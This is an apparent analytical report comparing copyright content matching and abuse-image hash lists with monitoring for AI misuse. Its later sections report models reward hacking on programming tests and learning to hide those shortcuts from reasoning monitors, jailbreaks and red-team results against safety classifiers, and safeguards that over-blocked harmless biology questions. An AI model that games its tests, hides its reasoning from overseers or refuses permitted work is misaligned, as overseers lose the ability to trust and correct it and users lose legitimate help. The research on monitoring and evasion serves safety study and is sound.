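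Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive requires more of platforms than US law does. They must make their best efforts to obtain licences and to keep out works that owners have identified, rather than wait for notices. The article also forbids measures that block lawful uploads, including quotation and parody, and requires a complaints procedure in which people review the decisions. This gives users more formal protection than US law does, but a user whose parody is blocked usually lacks the money and motive to sue that a studio has when its film slips through.

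By contrast, the March 2026 US Supreme Court decision that Midjourney relies on limited internet providers' contributory liability, according to Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026). Record labels had won a billion-dollar verdict against the provider Cox. They argued that Cox understood the law and put its profits first, according to TorrentFreak's *Record Labels Fire Back at Cox in $1B Supreme Court Piracy Case* (2025).

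The ruling makes it less risky to ignore a notice, but it probably won't change Content ID much. YouTube stores and plays the videos itself, so it could still face claims of direct infringement, and Article 17 still applies in Europe. YouTube also has a business reason to keep the system, through which it had paid copyright owners more than $12 billion by the end of 2024.

### The case for more matching and the case against

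Copyright owners can point to the many copies the system misses. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* describes unauthorised uploads with over 250 million views. More than 200,000 people had watched one copy of Disney's live-action *Lilo & Stitch*, which came out in May 2025. A film earns much of its money soon after release, so removing a copy a month later helps little. Owners can also argue that a match rarely silences anyone, since most claims leave the video up. *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law* (2017) accepts that automated enforcement may make platforms more hospitable to some kinds of user content, but warns that the burden on fair use may be excessive.

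Small owners have the strongest complaint about missed recordings. In the Content ID audit, the system claimed about 94% of recordings from the three major labels and 57% of those from independent labels. Lower matching thresholds would do little to help the independent labels. The researchers think most of the missed recordings have no usable reference file in the library, sometimes because the owner has no access to Content ID. Only 7,626 owners had access in 2025.

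Users object that more matching means more claims on lawful videos, and that the person with the least money has to correct each one. EFF, a digital-rights group, argues that Content ID discourages fair use and leads to unfair shakedowns of creators. Leaving the video up only partly solves the problem, because a claim can still take the video's income. Grosse Ruse-Khan (2020), in *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online*, points out that the debate has concentrated on blocking and has neglected these claims. A critic who lawfully quotes a song can lose the advertising revenue from a whole review.

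Users have a good case for human review of disputes, even if reviewing every claim isn't feasible. Reviewing 2.5 billion claims at one minute each would take about 21,000 full-time reviewers. At ten minutes each, the 12.8 million disputes would take about 1,100 reviewers, and the 267,000 counter-notifications to web-form removals would take 22. One of those 22 could have listened to Shokin's recording, looked at her evidence and asked Media Nov which work the recording matched.

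Arnórsson and colleagues suggest giving small owners wider access to matching while requiring stronger verification before anyone can block a video or take its income. This would help the illustrator find copies of her heron without letting a stranger who registered it first remove her post. It would cost YouTube more, and it would not help with parody, where the owner is genuine and the match is correct.

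## Matching known abuse images with the same tools

Platforms use perceptual hashes to find re-uploads of child sexual abuse images and, increasingly, of intimate images shared without the consent of the person shown. A correct match to a child sexual abuse image is almost never a lawful use such as parody, because ordinary users have no right to post these images for any purpose.

### How a hash list is built and checked

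Microsoft introduced PhotoDNA, a hash for this purpose, in 2009. It describes a picture with a set of numbers between 0 and 255, whereas PDQ uses single bits. Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) note in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* that Microsoft offers PhotoDNA to companies through its cloud service. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit that collects reports of child exploitation, also uses PhotoDNA in its reporting system, the CyberTipline.

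Hash lists of known abuse images start with human review. US companies must report suspected abuse material to NCMEC when they become aware of it, but they don't have to search for it. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* states that analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list for companies. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies that had chosen to receive them. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, has its own list of 3,224,085 hashes, according to its *All-time hash data*.

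Companies then hash what their users upload and compare the hashes with the lists. The non-profit Thorn makes software for this. Its *2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that 86 companies use its detection products and that about 1.1 trillion files have been processed.

Matching is useful here because the same files circulate for years. NCMEC has received images of one child more than 1.4 million times over two decades. In 2025, companies reported 29.4 million images, 13.9 million of them unique, and 26.3 million videos, 7.3 million of them unique. Recognising the repeats automatically leaves analysts more time for new files, which may show a child who is still in danger.

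StopNCII.org, a service for adults, builds its list without anyone looking at the pictures. According to SWGfL, the British charity that runs it, people create a hash of an intimate image on their own device, and the image never leaves the device. Participating platforms receive only the hash. UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* reports that the number of protected images almost doubled from 2024. NCMEC's Take It Down service does the same for pictures of people under 18, using PDQ. In 2025 it received more than 130,000 submissions covering 273,000 images and videos, compared with about 48,000 reports and 89,000 hashes in 2023.

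Nobody at StopNCII has seen the picture, so nobody there has confirmed that it is intimate. A person could register an ordinary press photograph, much as a stranger could register the illustrator's heron. The platform has to check later. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) calls such a hash "unverified" and tells platforms to review the first upload that matches it. If that upload is harmless, the hash may have been registered wrongly, or the match may be false. With perceptual hashing, a platform can therefore reject the registered hash because of a harmless upload only if it believes the two hashes are identical.

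### Newly generated pictures

Matching misses a newly generated picture because the picture isn't on any list yet. Once an analyst has assessed it, services can use its hash to block re-uploads, but the generator can make a different picture next time. Adults can also register deepfakes of themselves with StopNCII if they have the file.

The largest recent change is in video. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Images and videos together totalled 8,029, only 14% more than the year before, according to IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026). If IWF counted the same way in both years, still images fell from about 7,000 to 4,600, while videos rose from almost none to 43% of the total.

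AI-generated material remains a small part of what IWF handles. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) puts the number of reports containing realistic AI material at 491 in 2025, up from 193. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) puts confirmed reports of all kinds at 312,030, so about one in 640 contained realistic AI material. The true share is probably higher, because IWF says its analysts often recognise a picture as synthetic only when they already know the victim it depicts.

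CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* describes a British service through which children report sexual images of themselves. In the first six months of 2026, the service received 420 reports of images that the children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those images may come from ordinary editing software.

NCMEC's headline figure needs more care. It linked 1.5 million reports in 2025 to generative AI, but more than 1.1 million of them came from Amazon, which had detected possible abuse images in data for training AI models. Those reports are about what went into a model, and NCMEC says they contained no information that could help identify an offender or victim. NCMEC's *Generative AI* breaks down most of the rest:

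| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Using AI on an abuse file, with no text prompt included | More than 145,000 |
| Uploading a file with a prompt to try to generate abuse material | More than 30,000 |
| Generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | More than 7,000 |
| Too little information to tell | More than 200,000 |

In the first two groups, the user gave the AI tool a file. If that file is on a hash list, the developer can recognise it when the user submits it, even though nothing could match the new picture the tool generates. A platform that sees only the finished picture can't make this check.

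Companies also rarely say that a file is AI-generated. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff categorised more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies labelled just over 11,000.

### What classifiers add

Companies use classifiers to find new material. These are neural networks that learn from labelled examples and score how likely each new picture is to show abuse. A classifier doesn't need a reference for the picture, so it can flag a photograph or an AI-generated image the first time anyone uploads it.

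The classifier has to make the judgement that a person has already made for a file on NCMEC's list. It may have to guess whether somebody is 17 or 19, or whether a photograph of a naked toddler is a family picture. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Google had closed the account of a father who photographed his son's groin for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google didn't restore the account. For intimate images of adults, a classifier can recognise nudity but can't tell whether the person agreed to the posting.

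New abuse images are also rare among ordinary uploads, so even a low false-positive rate can produce far more wrong flags than correct ones. Suppose one upload in 100,000 is new abuse material, and a classifier catches 90% of it while flagging one innocent picture in 1,000. Out of 100 million uploads, it would flag 900 pictures correctly and about 100,000 wrongly. These rates are invented, and outside researchers can't easily measure the real ones because they aren't allowed to possess the test pictures.

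Ofcom, the UK regulator, nevertheless considers the tools good enough to recommend. Its *Statement* (2025), updated with final decisions on November 16, 2026, says certain services should use technology that can detect previously unidentified abuse images, and it extends hash matching for known images to more services. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that the duty to look for new material applies only to content people share publicly and would start in February 2027 if Parliament approves. Ofcom dropped a similar proposal for fraud because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for child abuse images.

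Ofcom can also order a company to use accredited software, including on private messages. The accuracy standards for accreditation came into force only in September, and Ofcom hasn't announced that any tool has met them.

### How this differs from copyright

| | Copyright | Child sexual abuse images | Intimate images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a matching upload be lawful? | Often, for example under a licence or as parody | Almost never | Yes, if the person shown consents |
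| Cost of a miss | Mainly lost income | The victim's images keep circulating | Distress, and damage to work and relationships |
| Cost of a false alarm | Lost income, sometimes a lost channel | A closed account and possibly a police investigation | A removed post, sometimes lost income or a lost account |
| Who may hold the original? | Anyone with a lawful copy | Police and a few authorised bodies | The person shown and anyone they allow |

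Child abuse images have almost no lawful use, so analysts can judge an image once and companies can rely on that decision every time the file appears. A film clip needs a new judgement each time, since it could be part of a review or a pirated copy. Intimate images are more like film clips, because an adult performer may sell a picture on one site while a former partner posts the same file on another without permission, and both copies have the same hash. StopNCII helps because the person who registers a picture is normally the one shown in it, but platforms largely have to take that on trust.

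A threshold is hard to choose because missed images and false matches can both do serious harm, so it matters how many matches a person checks. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) recommends more human review when a platform tunes its system to catch more or relies on unverified hashes. It accepts less when review would delay removal and the platform has good reason to trust its matches. Platforms should also consider how a mistake would harm the uploader, including through lost access and revenue, and how quickly they could reverse it.

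Secrecy about the originals makes mistakes harder to find. A studio can show a judge the film it says somebody copied, but a platform can't ask NCMEC for the picture behind a hash. In 2021 Apple announced a system to check photos on people's devices for known abuse images before the photos reached iCloud. Hawkes and colleagues describe the main objection, that a government could pressure Apple or NCMEC to add hashes of other pictures. Apple later abandoned the plan.

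Hash matching for abuse images otherwise shares the technical limits of perceptual hashing in general.

### What a hash can reveal

StopNCII and Take It Down ask people to share a hash of a picture instead of the picture itself. Take It Down told users on its website that nobody could recreate the picture from the hash. Hawkes and colleagues, most of them at Royal Holloway, University of London, tested this claim by using generative AI to reconstruct pictures from four kinds of hash, including PDQ, PhotoDNA and Apple's NeuralHash, and found that all four leaked information about the original picture.

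The researchers used celebrity portraits rather than intimate images. The reconstructions were imperfect but often had the right hair colour, hair length and face shape, and some of the background. PDQ's 256 bits are too few to hold a detailed photograph, so the AI must have filled in much of each face from what portraits generally look like. An attacker would get only an approximation, and might do worse with pictures more varied than portraits. Madden and colleagues had also judged three of the same hashes robust against reconstruction. But even a rough likeness reveals more than Take It Down's users had been told to expect.

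The researchers informed NCMEC and recommend protecting hashes as carefully as the original images. According to Royal Holloway's summary, they also advise services to explain the privacy risk of sharing a hash, so that people can weigh it against the risk of the picture spreading. Someone whose picture is already online loses little privacy by sharing its hash, but someone who shares a hash as a precaution may give away information about a picture that nobody else has.

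They also recommend private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find out which entries their lists have in common without revealing the others. The basic version finds only exact matches, so perceptual hashing, which has to allow for small differences, would need a version that takes more computation. In its code, Ofcom asks platforms to secure their hash databases against unauthorised access but doesn't require this method.

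### Removal and matching rules in 2026

The US Take It Down Act is separate from the NCMEC service of the same name. It gave platforms until May 19, 2026 to set up a process for removing intimate images posted without consent, a requirement enforced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026). After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the image and any known identical copies. This applies to both real pictures and "digital forgeries", such as AI-generated ones (FTC, *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now*, 2026).

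Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) lists what a removal request must contain: a signature, enough information to find the image, contact details and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is nonconsensual. The uploader has fewer protections than in a copyright dispute because the Act provides no counter-notification process. The Act also shields platforms that remove a lawful picture in good faith, so removing first is the safe choice for them, as it is with copyright notices.

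The Act requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies, but it doesn't explicitly require hash matching. Orrick notes that it is uncertain what these efforts involve. If "identical" means bit-for-bit the same, an ordinary cryptographic hash would be enough, and a resized copy would need a new removal request. Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act* reports that the FTC encourages platforms to use hashing and to share hashes with services such as NCMEC's.

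Ofcom's code calls for hash matching, and its measure for intimate images took effect on September 30, 2026. The measure applies to services at high risk of intimate image abuse if they mainly host pornography, have more than 700,000 monthly UK users, or store and share files. It also applies to large services at medium risk. Covered services should check publicly shared pictures and videos, old and new, against a database that Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) says should be at least as good as StopNCII's.

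The code tells each service to balance precision (the share of its matches that are correct) against recall (the share of abusive images it finds), but it sets no error rate. The service must record how it chose that balance and review the balance at least every six months. According to Ofcom (2026), a service can use another method if it proves that the method works equally well. Fines for breaking the underlying legal duties can reach 10% of global revenue.

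Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) reports that by late October the regulator had opened investigations into the providers of two adult services and had contacted 25 high-risk services. Several of these were adopting StopNCII's system, while some services had blocked UK visitors instead. Ofcom also plans to consult by the end of the year on how its codes should reflect a new UK requirement to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours.

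## Whether the copyright experience carries over to other AI harms

Hash matching moved from films to abuse images with few changes because in both cases the software looks for copies of known files. AI developers also monitor for harms that involve no known file to match. A user might ask a model for help with a chemical weapon or have it write thousands of messages for a romance scam. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, might fake the results of its work.

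Copyright enforcement offers years of experience with people who adapt to automated detectors, and it is tempting to treat that experience as a forecast for these other harms. As an argument, it runs:

1. Detectors that examine only outputs lose accuracy when people adapt to them.
2. The causes are general. The detector applies a fixed test, varying an output is cheap, people find out what gets through, and the feature that the software measures only stands in for what matters.
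3. Monitoring for other AI harms shares these causes.
4. So that monitoring will weaken in the same way.

### How much accuracy adaptation costs

Adaptation works in the laboratory, where researchers who knew everything about a detector could usually evade it. But few uploaders know that much, and attacks without that knowledge succeeded far less often. Evidence from real platforms is thin. YouTube publishes how many claims Content ID makes but not how many copies it misses, so we can't tell from its reports whether detection has got better or worse.

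Still, some adaptation takes no expertise, such as cropping a picture or shifting the pitch of a song. The claim therefore holds for people who adapt, but it doesn't cover how many will.

If most copyright violations on a site are plain re-uploads, a detector that finds only those is still worth running. Catching only the easy cases is less reassuring where a handful of people could do most of the harm. For example, a monitor could stop 95% of requests for help with weapons, all of them idle, and still miss every serious one.

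### Whether the causes are general

All four causes apply to copy detectors. PDQ does the same calculation on every file, and its code is public. Anyone can crop a picture in seconds or have an image generator draw another one. YouTube tells uploaders when Content ID makes a claim. PDQ measures a pattern of light and dark, which differs from what the illustrator cares about, whether somebody copied her heron. Spam filters have much the same weaknesses, so none of this is specific to copyright.

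But the list leaves out a lot of what went wrong in copyright. Nobody was trying to evade anything when Media Nov had Samantha Shokin's recording taken down, or when Content ID claimed old classical music that was free to use. A parody is lawful even when the software matches it accurately. These failures depend on who owns a work and what the law permits, and instructions for making a nerve agent have no licence to check. Using copyright to predict evasion means setting these failures aside, which leaves mostly laboratory attacks and a few accounts of real users adapting, such as the basketball viewers who got streamers to change their titles.

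An operator can also weaken some of the causes. Limiting attempts is the easiest to put into numbers. If each attempt gets past a monitor with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 5%, someone who gets three attempts has a 14% chance of success, and someone who gets 60 has a 95% chance. A developer that closes an account after three blocked requests therefore stops many more people with the same monitor, provided that they can't open new accounts. Persistence probably helps more than the formula suggests, because people learn from each refusal.

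### How other harms compare

| | Copyright | Dangerous technical help | Fraud and influence campaigns | Misconduct by AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a reference to match? | Yes, for registered works | Rarely; developers write rules about what to block | Sometimes, such as a known scam text | Rarely, except for known tricks |
| Does rewording remove the harm? | Sometimes | No, if the instructions still work | No, if the message still deceives | No, because the harm is in the action |
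| Who controls the checkpoint? | Usually a platform | The developer, unless people run the model themselves | The developer when the model writes, a platform when someone posts | The developer or the company using the agent |
| Can the monitor see prompts and accounts? | A platform sees the account but usually not the prompt | Usually, unless the developer keeps no data | The developer can see both; a platform sees only the posting account | Usually, along with the agent's actions |
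| What does one miss cost? | Mainly lost income | Usually little, at worst many deaths | Little for one message, a lot for a campaign | Anything from a bad piece of code to a serious security breach |

The best reason to doubt that these harms share copyright's problem is that rewording does not remove them. A model that retells a news story in its own words may take nothing that copyright protects, so the change that defeats a text filter can also remove the infringement. Instructions for making a weapon, however, are dangerous in any wording. Anyone who wants them has to preserve the dangerous content that the monitor looks for, much as a deepfake has to keep the face recognisable. A monitor that responds to meaning should therefore be harder to evade than a hash that responds to layout.

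That is an advantage, but meaning alone often doesn't settle whether a request is harmful. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that developing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom. The monitor is again measuring a proxy, in this case the topic of the request. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker can ask the same question, just as a licensed copy and a pirated copy have the same fingerprint.

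When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly, knowing that they would catch some harmless requests, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). They triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. But Constantin reports that they caught almost every biology question and passed it to an older, less capable model. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate permitted from restricted content, which cut these diversions by about 85%. Anthropic was therefore willing to let the new model answer most of the questions it had been diverting. The 85% figure doesn't show whether the number of dangerous questions getting through also rose.

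In fraud and influence campaigns, a single output may contain nothing wrong. A friendly message on a dating app, for example, does harm only because the sender is lying about who they are. A developer can look for evidence of this in the account's behaviour over time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps and systems for monitoring dissidents. These are the most notable cases the company found, so they don't show how many it missed. The report also says that sophisticated groups continuously test the company's safeguards, which is what we would expect from the copyright experience.

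A social network that receives only finished posts has no prompts to examine, so it is in much the same position as YouTube with an uploaded video. AI developers can also lack the data they need to detect misuse. Anthropic, for example, retains no conversation data for some business customers, which makes it hard to notice misuse spread across many requests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). In November the company began a public test of a system that flags such misuse while the data stays in the customer's own cloud.

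When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer can't see the prompts, close an account or keep a filter switched on.

### What a developer can do that a platform cannot

Monitoring for these harms could weaken less than copyright enforcement has, even if all four causes apply to both. A developer that runs its own model can judge an answer together with the request and the account's history. It can also keep the monitor private, limit the number of attempts, and retrain the monitor when someone finds a gap. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented attempt to use these advantages.

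In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted content. It permits explaining the properties of household chemicals, for example, but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes many example requests and answers for each category, and other software translates, paraphrases and disguises them. The researchers then train two classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. To cover a new danger, the developer changes the rules and generates new examples.

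The researchers were mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get a model to answer most of the forbidden questions in a field. Someone who wants to make a weapon needs reliable answers to many questions, so a method that works once is much less useful than one that works nearly every time. In this respect, dangerous technical help is easier to monitor than copyright, where a single missed upload is a complete copy of the film.

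They tested an early version by inviting 405 people to attack it for prizes of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours of combined attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but only because of a fault in the software around the classifier. However, this version refused far too many harmless requests to be practical.

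A later version, built for everyday use, refused over 95% of a set of automated attacks it had not been trained on, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. Its refusal rate on real user requests was 0.38 percentage points higher, and it used 23.7% more computing power. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug bounty, which offered rewards for breaking the system, had found one universal jailbreak.

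*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to that system. The researchers found that the earlier design missed two kinds of attack, partly because one classifier examined the request and the other examined only the answer, and some answers look harmless unless they are read with the request. The new classifier therefore examines both together. This takes more computation, so the researchers added a lighter first check that passes only suspicious exchanges to the new classifier.

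They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got useful detail on more than five of the test questions:

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Real requests refused | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and answer together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
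| The same, in two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest gain is in cost. The final version adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, down from about 23.7% for the earlier design. The drop in refusals is smaller than it first appears. The paper compares its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the earlier design refused only 0.073% in the paper's own comparison.

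The evidence that the final version is harder to break is encouraging but limited. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between tests, so the comparison isn't exact.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours of attacks. But experts working outside the reward programme found some for the previous, two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. So a prize contest doesn't reveal everything a well-equipped attacker could do.

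Evasion also made the protected model less accurate. On a set of difficult science questions, two of the attacks on the earlier design cut its accuracy from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. Copy detectors showed a similar tradeoff, since larger changes to a picture evaded detection more often but also spoiled the picture. The loss may matter more for instructions, which can be useless to someone who can't tell which steps are wrong, than for a film, which is only unpleasant to watch when spoiled. The researchers expect that attackers could find methods that do less damage.

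The final version's low-compute first check is a *probe*, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity as it writes. The probe tended to make different mistakes from the classifiers that read only text, so combining it with a text classifier caught more attacks than combining two text classifiers. TrustMark and DINOv2 complemented each other less well because they often missed the same copies. With the probe, Anthropic's strongest system no longer relies on outputs alone, or even on text alone, so its success doesn't count against the claim that detectors confined to outputs lose accuracy.

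Retraining a classifier has helped too. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon reported a way of getting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, supply code to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw the model. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the government lifted the controls on June 30, 19 days after imposing them. The model returned the next day with a retrained classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often. By Anthropic's account, government testers described the new safeguards as "extraordinarily strong", but the 99% figure applies to one known method and is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

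Other monitors review whole conversations instead of blocking single answers. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude rate each conversation for possible misuse just after it responds, and give it a priority for human review. With a 1% false-positive rate, the ratings flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for misuse that both missed. But the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods hadn't identified. Because harmful conversations are rare, a 1% false-positive rate would still produce many wrong flags, but these matter less when a flag leads to a review instead of a refusal.

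For AI agents, a developer can often read the model's written reasoning, the notes that many models produce before they act. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested how much this helps detect misbehavior. During training, one of OpenAI's models had learned two tricks for passing programming tests without doing the work. A monitor, itself a weaker model than the one it was checking, caught 60% of these cases when it read only the model's actions and final answers, and 95% when it could also read the reasoning.

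The researchers knew which cases to count because a simple text search could find both tricks afterwards. That method can't measure how many unknown tricks a monitor misses. Still, the gap between 60% and 95% is good evidence that output-level monitoring is weak partly because the monitor lacks information, which a developer can do something about.

Copyright enforcement is therefore the most reliable guide where monitors work under similar conditions, as a social network does when it checks finished posts, and the least reliable where a developer controls access and can see the whole exchange. But a developer also needs much better results when one miss could kill people, so a miss rate that a film studio would accept could be far too high for requests for help with weapons.

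### Formal limits on filtering

Two theoretical papers examine whether any filter could catch every harmful output. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result which implies that no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is acceptable. A filter therefore can't correctly judge every program that a language model might write. The theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones, but the researchers note that malware detection is difficult in practice too.

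They also prove a limit that applies to texts of bounded length. When an output's meaning depends on something only the user and the model know, a filter that sees only the output can't determine whether it is harmful, and would have to allow everything or nothing. They add that several harmless answers can combine into something harmful, which checking each answer separately won't detect.

The limit they describe on judging outputs alone doesn't apply to a monitor that also examines the request, and they did not consider monitors that read the model's internal activity. They recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, by controlling who can use a system and monitoring what users do. Anthropic's account-level monitoring is broadly similar.

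*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that there could be models for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. A filter as powerful as the model might do better, but the developer would need a reason to trust it and not the model.

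For outputs, they prove a similar limit that holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It applies when the harm is itself hard to judge, and their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain kinds of client. They conclude that filters without access to a model's internals can't guarantee safety.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in these proofs are contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them. They cite the 2016 theft of over $60 million from a system built on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. That is a reason to take the results seriously, but the proofs only rule out a filter that works for every possible model. They leave open whether a filter could work well for the models people use, and how much time or skill evasion would take.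 A developer can't promise that its filter will catch everything, but it can still make evasion slow, expensive and unreliable.

### When the model in training adapts

So far, people have done the adapting. A model can also adapt to a monitor during training, without anyone intending it.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes the model learns a shortcut that scores well without doing the task, as OpenAI's model did. Researchers call this reward hacking. Models often mention shortcuts in their written reasoning, so penalising those mentions might seem a good way to discourage the shortcuts.

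Google did this by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model:

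| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Under the penalty, the model talked less about shortcuts, but its solutions showed more signs of them. Anyone monitoring only the model's words would have thought the penalty was working. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly level, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

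The 61% fall was in words, and the number of shortcuts the model mentioned probably fell much less. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start would become 126 by the end. The model mentioned 89 of the first 100 and would mention 80 of the 126. The number it didn't mention would roughly quadruple, from 11 to 46, but a monitor that read the reasoning perfectly could still catch almost two in three shortcuts.

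Baker and colleagues had found a similar effect in a deliberate experiment. They trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. With a little of this training, the model solved more tasks than one trained without the penalty and cheated no more. With more training, it learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat.

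When a model learns during training to evade a monitor of its reasoning, all four causes of evasion by people are present. The monitor applies a fixed test, the model produces many variations, and the score gives the training process feedback on which ones got through. The monitor also uses mentions of cheating as a proxy for cheating itself. A picture that evades PDQ and reasoning that evades a monitor both lack the feature the detector measures but keep what its operator wanted to prevent.

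Training can make a model stop mentioning its shortcuts even if it has no intent to hide them and no information that a monitor exists. If two attempts take the same shortcut and only one mentions it, the silent attempt scores better, so training makes silence more likely without anyone deciding to exploit the gap. The change also becomes part of the model, so it can affect the work of users who have never tried to evade anything, whereas an uploader who learns to disguise a film doesn't change other people's uploads.

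The developer has more control here than YouTube has over its uploaders. It decides what affects the score, so it can read the reasoning without penalising what the model writes there. Dragan and Popa give the accidental run as an example of why Google avoids penalising the reasoning. This restraint has drawbacks, because a small amount of the penalty did help in the OpenAI experiment and companies have other reasons to shape the reasoning, such as making it shorter or fit to show to users. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers may have to accept somewhat weaker or more expensive models to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring.

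A monitor could influence training indirectly even if it has no effect on the score. If engineers fix only the flaws it reveals, the model can still learn the shortcuts the monitor misses. Baker and colleagues raised this possibility but had not found evidence of it.
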